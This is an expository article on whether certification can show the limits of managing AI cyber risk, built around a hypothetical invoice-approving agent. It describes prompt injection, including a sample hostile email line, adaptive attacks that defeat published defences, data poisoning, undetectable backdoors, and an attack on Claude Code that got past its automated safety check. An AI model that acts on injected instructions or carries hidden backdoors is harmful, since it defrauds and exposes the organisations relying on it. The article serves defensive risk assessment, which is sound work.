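# Certification of AI systems and the limits of cyber risk management

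## What certification and cyber risk management are

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that something meets stated requirements, usually taken from a published standard. A kettle, a welder, a hospital's record-keeping and a piece of software can all be certified. Cyber risk management is how an organisation finds out how attackers could harm it through its computer systems and keeps that harm within its risk tolerance, meaning the loss or disruption its leaders have decided to accept. Certification becomes relevant to cyber risk management when an organisation buys technology that it cannot examine itself and has to rely on someone else's examination.

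Artificial intelligence has put many organisations in that position. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 87% of survey respondents named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of the previous year. The share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools rose from 37% to 64% in a year, though about a third still had none. The 64% includes the 24% of organisations that assessed a tool only once. These results don't show an adopter which cyber risks of an AI system it can keep within tolerance, but a certificate might.

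### An agent that approves invoices

A hypothetical company runs an AI agent, a language model that can act through other software as well as write text. The agent reads emails from suppliers and approves their invoices, up to £5,000 each and £20,000 a day. Staff reconcile the accounts at close of business every second day by comparing payments with orders and deliveries.

Suppose an attacker takes control of what the agent approves just after a reconciliation. Four invoices of £5,000 use up a day's allowance, so the attacker can get eight false invoices, worth £40,000 in total, paid in the two days before the next reconciliation. This figure assumes that the reconciliation catches the false invoices and that the payment software enforces the caps, because an instruction in the agent's prompt offers little protection once somebody else controls the agent. If the reconciliation happens at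 midday, the two-day window touches three calendar days and the worst case rises to £60,000.

The agent has also read the suppliers' bank details and prices, and no daily cap applies to those.

### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a family of standards, numbered from 17000, on how to check whether things meet requirements. *Conformity assessment* (2020), which ISO/IEC reviewed and confirmed in 2025, defines the vocabulary. Its umbrella term, conformity assessment, means "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The thing assessed can be almost anything, including a design, a set of data, a claim, a person or an organisation.

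An assessor checks only the specified requirements, so the assessment does not cover a danger that they omit. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element cannot support a claim that the pot is electrically safe, however well the laboratory tests the cord.

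Assessments also differ by who carries them out. The organisation that supplies the object carries out a first-party assessment. ISO/IEC counts an internal audit as first-party even when an outside consultant does it, because the consultant works under the supplier's control. A buyer who inspects a supplier is a second party and has a user's interest in the result. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no such interest.

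Carnahan and Phelps describe the work as a sequence in which someone gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit. Testing follows a set procedure to measure a characteristic, while inspection relies more on professional judgement. An audit is a systematic, independent and documented review of records and other facts against requirements. An auditor visiting the vendor of the invoice agent would ask for its security policy, its incident log and proof that staff follow both, but would not normally try to fool the agent.

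A reviewer then decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If it is, the responsible body issues an attestation, a statement that the object fulfils the requirements. An attestation issued by the supplier is called a supplier's declaration of conformity, and one issued by a third party is called certification. Some schemes add surveillance, which repeats some of the checks at intervals so that the statement stays valid.

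Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent to do its work. Accreditors declare their own compliance with the standard that governs them, and peers from other accreditation bodies may examine them, so the chain of independent checking eventually ends. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, reported in *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* that a single new global organisation took over the international recognition arrangements on 1 January 2026. Under these arrangements, an assessment by an accredited body in one country should count in others.

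Assurance is the widest of these terms. It covers any evidence and argument that justify confidence in a claim about a system or organisation, whether or not they lead to a certificate. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a UK government advisory body, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. People can trust a system that does not deserve it and take on a risk they are unaware of, or they can avoid a trustworthy system and lose its benefits. Assurance therefore has to establish whether a system deserves trust, then communicate that finding to the people who need it, at a level of detail they can use. Certification communicates the finding in a condensed form, which can leave out much of the detail.

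### What a certificate can be about

Buyers who mistake one kind of certificate for another can be reassured by the wrong one. The table shows what the invoice company would learn from each. Strictly speaking, a testing laboratory is accredited rather than certified, but vendors display accreditations and certifications in much the same way.

| What the assessor examines | Standard that governs the work | What the company learns about its invoice agent |
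|---|---|---|
| An organisation's processes | ISO/IEC 17021-1, for certifiers of management systems | The vendor manages security in an orderly way |
| A product | ISO/IEC 17065, for certifiers of products | A particular version of the agent met particular requirements |
| A testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025, for laboratories | The laboratory can run its tests competently, on this agent or any other |
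| A person | ISO/IEC 17024, for certifiers of people | An individual assessor has the skills for the job |

Only the product certificate is about the agent itself, and its value depends on the scope of evaluation, meaning the exact product, version, configuration and setting that the certificate covers. If the vendor swaps the underlying model, the certificate describes a product the company no longer uses. The certificate's value also depends on the type of requirement the certifier applied. Carnahan and Phelps contrast a performance standard for water pipes, which sets a pressure the pipe must withstand and a test to check it, with a design standard that requires copper of a certain gauge. For the invoice agent, a performance requirement would be that it resists a stated attack, while a design requirement would be that the vendor has fitted an email filter, whether or not the filter works.

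Official effort in the UK has focused mostly on the people and firms that assess AI systems. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government considered certifying individual assessors, certifying the processes they use and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals because it judged the market too immature for the other two, and it left the certification of AI products out of scope. One concern was that certifying an assurance process could suggest a consensus on good practice that does not yet exist. Even the work on individuals is at an early stage. When the trade association techUK reviewed progress in *One year on*, ahead of a September 2026 meeting, the field still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body.

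Accreditation for certifiers of AI management systems was further along. In September 2025 UKAS had seven certifiers close to completing the process and twelve more at an earlier stage. UKAS accredits the certifier, the certifier certifies the vendor's management system, and the management system governs the people who built the agent. None of these steps requires anyone to test how the agent responds to a hostile email.

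### Managing cyber risk, step by step

*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2025), a World Economic Forum white paper produced with the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre at the University of Oxford, sets out seven steps for senior people responsible for an organisation's risks.

They start with context: the organisation's place in the AI supply chain, its line of business, the countries it works in, how much the AI does without human oversight, and who might want to attack. The invoice company buys its AI rather than building it, so it has no training process to defend. But it has given the agent a lot of autonomy, and payment systems attract criminals. Next it names the reward it expects, perhaps the hours clerks will save on small invoices. It does this early because leaders cannot later judge whether a remaining risk is worth accepting unless they know what they get in return.

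The third step is to look for vulnerabilities. The white paper maps an AI system from its training data and inputs, through the model, to its outputs, together with the storage, interfaces and monitoring tools around them. Attackers have a way in at every point on the map, and the main attacks are these:

- Prompt injection hides instructions in content an AI system reads, so that the system acts on them; a supplier's email could carry a line telling the agent that a new bank account already has approval.
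- Jailbreaking uses carefully worded requests to get a model to break its own rules.
- Model evasion alters an input so that the model misjudges it, as when a doctored invoice passes for a real one.
- Data poisoning alters training data to change how a model later behaves.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a certain reference number on an invoice.
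- Data leakage exposes confidential material through the model's answers, its stored data or its logs.
- Model theft gives an attacker a copy of the model itself.
- Conventional intrusion exploits flaws in the servers and software on which the model runs.

The fourth step is to assess impact. The World Economic Forum recommends drawing a harm-propagation tree, which starts with the initial event and branches into whatever could follow from it, then whatever could follow from that. The tree for a false payment is fairly short. The payment costs the invoice company up to £40,000 and perhaps leaves a real supplier unpaid, who then holds back a delivery. The tree for a leak of bank details has no obvious end. The leak exposes the suppliers to fraud, and brings in lawyers, a regulator and possibly claims for compensation.

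At the fifth step the organisation chooses controls. Many are well established, such as patching, access control and dividing up networks so that a break-in cannot spread. Others need adapting, such as incident plans, which need criteria for switching the AI off. The white paper also lists controls that organisations still had to develop: security for training data, curation of prompts, verification of outputs, monitoring for manipulation, and red teaming, in which testers attack the system as an enemy would. Most of these deal with the model, its inputs or its outputs. In January 2025 people still did most of the output checking, which is a problem for an agent meant to spare them that work.

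Residual risk is the risk that remains after the organisation has applied controls. In the sixth step, leaders weigh this risk against the reward and either accept or refuse it. If they refuse, the organisation has to add controls. The seventh step is to repeat the process, since attackers, technology and business use all change.

The sixth step is important, but the white paper covers it in only one paragraph. It requires leaders to know roughly how big the residual risk is and to have further controls they can add. The World Economic Forum addresses this difficulty elsewhere in the white paper, advising organisations to plan how they would overcome a compromise where assurance about the AI or its defences is limited. They could, for instance, add controls outside the system or reconsider what data the AI sees. Containment is the use of restrictions like these, enforced outside the model,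 to cap the harm a compromised model can do. The invoice company's payment caps are an example, provided the payment software enforces them.

### Four responses to a risk, and where they run out

The UK government's *Responding to and mitigating security risks*, guidance for teams that run public digital services, lists four standard responses to a risk. An organisation can reduce the risk by adding controls (treat), accept it (tolerate), avoid it (terminate) or pass it to someone else (transfer).

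Reducing a risk means making an attack less likely or less harmful until the risk is acceptable. The invoice company could filter incoming email or lower the daily cap. Accepting a risk makes sense when its likelihood and impact are both low, especially when a remedy would cost more than it is worth, and the organisation should keep the decision under review. Avoiding a risk can mean giving up the activity, but the UK government guidance also includes narrower measures, such as leaving sensitive data in the system where it originated. The company could keep suppliers' bank details in its finance software, out of the agent's reach. Transferring a risk, through insurance or an indemnity from a supplier, moves responsibility for the loss without reducing the risk. An insurer might repay the £40,000, for example, but leaked bank details would remain exposed. For this reason, transfer is often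 unsuitable, according to the guidance.

Of the four responses to a risk, avoidance is the only one an organisation can use without knowing much about the risk or its controls. Reducing a risk to within tolerance requires evidence that the control works, and accepting a risk responsibly or insuring it at a sensible price requires some idea of its size.

The limit of cyber risk management can be defined as the point beyond which an organisation has no sound evidence that its controls keep a risk within its tolerance. Because this definition concerns evidence rather than harm, a company can be far past its limit for years and suffer nothing, and one well inside its limit can still lose money, though no more than it had decided it could bear. An organisation past the limit can still go ahead, but its leaders are then accepting a risk whose size they do not know.

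The first risk to consider is false payments. If the invoice company can tolerate a loss of £50,000 from one incident, its worst case of £40,000 is acceptable. If it can tolerate only £25,000, the worst case is too high, but the company can reduce it enough by reconciling every day or cutting the daily cap to £12,500. Organisations that follow NIST guidance record both the likelihood and the impact of each threat in a risk register. Here the company can leave the likelihood blank, because the caps limit the impact of an incident even if every hostile email succeeds.

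The leak of supplier data is different because no cap limits the loss. The risk therefore depends on how likely the agent is to give way under attack, and the company has no figure for that. Unless the company gets a figure that holds up against a determined attacker, or takes the data away from the agent, this risk lies beyond the limit. Both risks come from the same agent and mailbox, so a single verdict of "secure" or "insecure" would be of little use to the people deciding whether to switch the agent on.

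### The case for certifying limits

Few buyers could locate the limit by themselves. They would have to attack their own AI systems about as well as an enemy can, usually without access to the inner workings of a model that belongs to someone else. Specialists have trouble too. The UK government found that assurance firms struggle both to hire people with the right mix of skills and to get the information they need about the systems they assess. Still, one competent examination could serve many buyers, and that is the attraction of a certificate. The argument for using one to show organisations where their limits lie has three premises:

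1. Controls on the model cannot yet keep some AI cyber risks within a stated tolerance.
2. An assessor who examines a system can show which risks these are, and how far the controls hold the others.
3. A certifier can report this in a form that buyers can trust and act on.

The premises can fail separately. If vendors could harden their models against every attack listed above, an ordinary pass certificate would be enough, and nobody would need a map of limits. Even if they cannot, an assessor may not be able to measure the weakness, because a team that fails to break into a system learns something about its own attacks but perhaps not much about the next attacker's. A sound measurement can still be wasted if the vendor pays the certifier and picks a lenient one, or if buyers look at the certification logo without reading what the certificate covers.

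A certificate is also an awkward form for reporting limits, because it attests that requirements are fulfilled. ISO/IEC allows a conformity assessment to demonstrate that requirements are not fulfilled, but a vendor has little reason to pay for a public record of that. A certificate of limits would have to include both kinds of finding. For the invoice agent, it might state that the payment caps limit losses from false invoices to £40,000 between reconciliations under listed conditions, and that the assessor found no sound evidence that anything keeps the disclosure of supplier data within any tolerance.

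## AI cyber risks that controls do not reliably stop

The case for certifying limits begins with the premise that controls on the model cannot yet keep some AI cyber risks within a stated tolerance. Researchers have tested this premise most thoroughly for prompt injection and backdoors. Their evidence supports it for both, although developers made a lot of progress against prompt injection in 2026.

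### Why a risk may lie beyond the limit

An organisation may lack sound evidence that its controls hold a risk for any of four reasons:

- Nobody knows a control that works. The invoice company, for example, cannot buy anything that reliably stops a language model from acting on instructions hidden in a supplier's email.
- Nobody can measure the risk. If the invoice agent had a backdoor, testers who did not know its trigger would see a normal agent. The company would have no basis for entering any likelihood in its risk register.
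- The control belongs to a supplier. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that attacks on a browser agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without Anthropic's safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. A company that relies on those safeguards depends on something that Anthropic designs, runs and can change.
- The evidence has gone out of date. Anthropic published attack results for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, for Opus 4.8 in May and for Claude Fable 5 in June. If a vendor moved its agent to each new model, a buyer who had checked the February results would by summer be relying on figures for a model the agent no longer used.

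The right response depends on why controls do not reliably stop a risk. A company can negotiate with its supplier over safeguards, as the World Economic Forum advises when a third party hosts the AI, and it can pay for a new test to replace outdated evidence. But it cannot negotiate for or buy a control that nobody has invented, or a measurement that nobody knows how to make.

### Why a language model has no boundary between data and instructions

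Older software had a similar problem, which developers learned to fix. Suppose a website asks for a visitor's name and inserts the answer into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of a command instead of a name may get the database to run it. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language used to write database commands. Developers prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command.

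A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. That sequence includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a supplier's email. Developers can train the model to give more weight to their instructions than to anything in an email, or mark the email as untrusted. The model then usually behaves as intended, but nothing in how it works prevents it from following instructions in the email.

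In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C concluded that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as fully as they can SQL injection. The post likens a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is, in the NCSC's phrase, "inherently confusable", so organisations should treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product will remove.

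The NCSC therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the model can do anything its tools allow, and to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model to contain the attack. It advises buyers to be wary of products that vendors claim can "stop" prompt injection, and of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

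This argument is based on how current models work, and the NCSC presents its conclusion as likely, not certain. Someone may yet design a model that keeps instructions separate from data. Companies have coped for decades with clerks who fall for forged supplier emails, but an attacker with access to the model behind an agent can test emails on it for weeks before sending one, which is not possible with a clerk. A model without a firm boundary might still resist nearly every attack in practice, so it matters how well the available defences work.

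### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, reports attacks on twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The inventors of most of these defences had reported an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal in a given test, close to zero. Most of their tests were easy because they reused fixed collections of known attacks or ran general-purpose attack software with little computing power.

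Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change the attack to defeat it. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed attack texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and produced new variants of the best ones. One version used information from inside the model about which changes would help, another trained a language model to write better attacks, and a third generated new attacks from successful ones. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

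| Kind of defence | How it should work | Attack success rate after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Extra wording in the prompt steers the model away from attacks | Above 95% for all three |
| Training: Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering: Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | A separate detector looks for attacks and blocks them | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
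| Secret knowledge: Data Sentinel, MELON | The defender runs a hidden check that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers, taken together, succeeded every time.

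The tests partly favoured the attackers. Nasr and colleagues gave them plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computing it would take to beat it. In attacks on the filters, the search program also received the filter's score for how suspicious each attempt was, which a criminal emailing the invoice agent probably could not see. The researchers accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about how often a criminal would succeed than about the original figures, which gave buyers almost no information about determined attackers. A company that had installed MetaSecAlign because of its 2% figure would have had no sound evidence that the risk was within its tolerance.

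### How few poisoned documents suffice

Data poisoning happens before a system is in use, unlike prompt injection, and often before the buyer has heard of the product. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. On that assumption, large models were fairly safe, because 0.1% of their training data is more than most attackers could plant.

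In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a simple backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

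The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training text. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that text, so a developer could truthfully have said that 99.99984% of its data was clean even though the attack had worked.

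The team found the same pattern when it planted backdoors during fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. These backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. A phrase that merely resembled the trigger usually had no effect, so the model would still look safe to a tester who guessed the trigger almost correctly.

It is uncertain how much this matters for the invoice agent, because gibberish is a nuisance rather than a theft and commercial models can be far larger than 13 billion parameters. In one of the experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, though how much depended on how the researchers had planted it. The study is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a particular product, but it removes the main reason for assuming that a large model is safe, which is that its training data would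 dilute the poison.

### What the proof of undetectable backdoors shows

A dishonest developer is a more powerful attacker than an outsider who poisons training data, because the developer controls all of the training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about such a developer. In its setting, a customer pays someone else to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve" and "reject", and then wants to check that the developer trained it honestly.

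The first applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, which let a computer verify who sent a message. The dishonest trainer keeps a secret key and builds a signature check into the model. When an input contains a valid signature, hidden in seemingly insignificant details, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Nobody without the key can produce such an input in a realistic amount of time, so a customer can test the model for years without finding any misbehaviour. Someone who can examine the model's internals might notice the check.

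The second result rules out that possibility too, but only for certain training methods that build a classifier on randomly chosen features of the data. The trainer can use the prescribed method and data and tamper only with the random numbers. Even a customer who sees the model's full design, its parameters and all its training data then cannot tell it from one trained without tampering.

The first proof rules out a general test that clears a model of backdoors by observing its answers, which is often the only kind of test a buyer can run. The second proof does not cover the methods developers use to train large language models, so it does not establish that a fully inspected language model could hide a backdoor forever. Both proofs assume that the attacker trains the model and that some mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer, as most modern cryptography does. Neither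 proof addresses how often developers cheat.

More recently, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) suggests that an outside poisoner is less able to hide a backdoor. A poisoned model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. If the attacker's examples can teach the model this rule, a defender can learn it from the same number of examples by repeating the attacker's training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant the backdoor by poisoning. Consistent with the proof, experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

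This result mainly helps investigators, because the defender needs access to the model's internals and a supply of inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which may exist only after an incident. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting whether a model has a backdoor, and the proof covers only reconstruction. It does not cover Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors, because these enter through random numbers or directly through the model's parameters. The invoice company has neither the model's internals nor any known triggers, so it still could not identify a specific backdoor to record in its risk register.

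### How far attack success rates have fallen

The company could at least record an attack success rate for prompt injection, and these rates have fallen. Developers now publish them in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's account of Anthropic's June card, reports that adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, which was released less than two weeks earlier.

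OpenAI has made similar progress, partly by automating the attacker. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that the company trained to find weaknesses in its other models, because its latest ones had already come close to the maximum score on the usual tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the results for GPT-5.6 Sol in August. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, the kind the invoice agent faces, are hidden in emails, web pages and other material the model reads. They succeeded 3.77% of the time. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for that newer model, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so just under 3% of indirect attacks still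 succeeded.

Independent tests also show that some models now resist prompt injection well, while others hardly resist it at all. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public comparison in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon performed best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time when they had up to 15 tries, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On these figures, switching from Nemotron to Gemini could cut the success rate about fortyfold. Few controls on the model offer a buyer as large a reduction, and choosing a different model requires no technical skill.

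However, a model's resistance to attack in one use does not carry over to every other use. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, as a person does with a mouse and keyboard, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards on. Even a low success rate is hard to interpret when attackers can try repeatedly.

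Skilled people also keep finding ways past the controls. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to hijack AI agents without their users noticing. Its co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies. The 464 entrants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and broke every model at least once. Those models are older than the ones in the December comparison. But PromptArmor, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, reports in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks have worked on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which came second in Gray Swan's test.

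The attack success rate published for an AI system can be far lower than the rate a skilled attacker achieves, as happened in August 2026. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Claude Code, its programming agent, in a mode that replaces human approvals with an automatic safety check. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that set-up, and it worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. Rehberger never told the agent to do anything harmful. Each step looked like a sensible way to complete an ordinary request, which makes such an attack difficult to detect for a defence that looks for suspicious instructions.

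Better training may narrow such gaps, but training on more attacks is not always better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained one version of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool and another version on 4,282 from a second tool. On 40 especially vulnerable tasks, new attacks succeeded up to 47.5% of the time against the version trained on the larger collection, compared with 27.5% for the other. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in different words.

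They then built a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks on these agents succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who could revise their attempts about 250 times broke up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks. Nasr and colleagues found rates above 90% a year earlier, but they used different tests, so the two results do not measure a trend. Still, the results suggest that a defence can now fail against an adaptive attacker on some tasks without failing on most.

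### The European Commission's view in 2023, and the position now

In a 2023 report on the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's planned AI Act, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre acknowledged that the state of the art in securing AI models had limits. Buyers at the time had little information about how well models resisted prompt injection. Developers now measure prompt injection and publish the results, outsiders compare models from different companies, and the best models resist the great majority of the attacks in those comparisons.

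Attack success rates have fallen, but the underlying limits have changed less. Language models still have no enforced boundary between data and instructions, and a low success rate in one test does not guarantee that the next skilled attacker will also rarely succeed. Defenses against backdoors have not improved comparably in ways a buyer could use. Kaneko's result helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, but no test of a model's answers can certify that it has no trigger.

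The premise therefore holds, but how much it matters depends on the organisation's risk tolerance. A company that used a model like Gemini 4 Argon only to sort incoming invoices into folders could probably accept an attack success rate of 2 or 3%, since a misfiled invoice takes a few minutes to fix. The invoice company's agent, however, can also read its suppliers' bank details. One successful email could expose them, and an attacker can send more than 15.

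## What testing can and cannot prove about attacks

The second premise in the case for certifying limits is that an assessor can show which risks controls do not reliably stop, and how far they limit the others. The first is easier to show. If a tester's email gets the invoice agent to disclose a supplier's bank details, the company knows without statistics that the attack works on that version of the agent. Showing that a control holds is harder, because the evidence consists of failed attacks and there is always another attack to try.

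### From failed attacks to an upper bound

Suppose testers send the agent n hostile emails and all of them fail. Call p the chance that an email of the kind they send would succeed. If the emails are independent trials, meaning that each has the same chance p whatever happened to the others, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. A high value of p would make such a clean run unlikely, so statisticians conventionally rule out any p for which it would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

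p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is very close to 3/n if n is more than a few dozen. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the same rule in terms of the number of trials needed. Showing that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure for 95% confidence, or 4,600 for 99%.

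If the invoice agent withstands 5,000 test attacks, the upper bound on p, the chance that a single attack succeeds, is about 0.06%. An attacker can still send many emails, and the chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^m. At p = 0.06%, that chance is about 45% for 1,000 attempts.

| Test attacks, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
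|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 5,000 | 0.060% | 45% |
| 50,000 | 0.0060% | 6% |

The 45% figure is the worst case consistent with the test, not a forecast, since the true rate may be well below the bound. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for some time without failing should expect only an even chance that it will run as long again. By the paper's formula, which gives something closer to a forecast, an agent that has withstood 5,000 attacks has about a 17% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000. A 17% chance is probably still too high if the damage from a leak has no cap. To bring the worst case for 1,000 attempts below 5%, the testers would need about 58,000 attacks without a breach.

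The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic's safeguards were on, compared with 3.7% when they were off. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2.3% with safeguards on. This is good evidence that the safeguards help, since at a true rate of 3.7% there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing no successes in 129 trials, but it is much weaker evidence that the problem is solved. If the true rate were 2.3%, an attacker with 15 attempts would have a 29% chance of succeeding at least once.

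### When attempts are not independent

In practice, repeated attempts do not raise the success rate quite as the formula predicts. The table compares reported success rates with those expected if attempts were independent. The figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are Anthropic's, quoted in Schneier's (2026) *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Those for Opus 4.5, an older model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

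| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, reported | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed within the first few attempts, leaving mostly the hard ones for later attempts. A buyer therefore cannot work out the risk from repeated attacks using the single-attempt success rate alone, and needs the success rates for both single and repeated attempts.

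This makes persistent attackers less of a threat, but it also makes tests less informative. If the 5,000 emails sent to the invoice agent were rewordings of 50 tricks, they could provide little more evidence than 50 trials, and the upper bound would be closer to 6% than 0.06%. The August 2026 test of Claude Code ran 72 scenarios ten times each, so its upper bound is 0.4% if all 720 runs were independent and 4% if only the scenarios were.

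The measured success rate of attacks also depends on what the tester counts as a trial. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models of the time. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. The organisers instead calculated success per user session. By that measure, indirect attacks aimed at breaching confidentiality, the kind the invoice company fears for its suppliers' data, succeeded 29.8% of the time.

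### Random failures and adaptive attackers

None of these corrections explains why Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code then worked most of the time, but the attack was not drawn at random from the collection the testers had used.

An upper bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same distribution as the test attacks, meaning the same kinds in the same proportions. Suppose one wording always fools the invoice agent, but the testers' software would produce it only once in ten million emails. The success rate for the testers' emails is then one in ten million, and their bound of 0.06% is correct, but an attacker who finds the wording succeeds every time. A low failure rate means few failures in ordinary use because rare inputs stay rare, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for the rare input and then sends it every time.

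Engineers who test software for accidental failures already require future inputs to have the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin sets out this requirement and gives an example of how easily it can be broken. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a specific combination of inputs switches that mode on. If a customer's inputs matched the recorded ones except that they included this combination, the software would fail despite its excellent record. Ladkin adds that a malicious insider who knew the combination could keep the software out of action almost continually.

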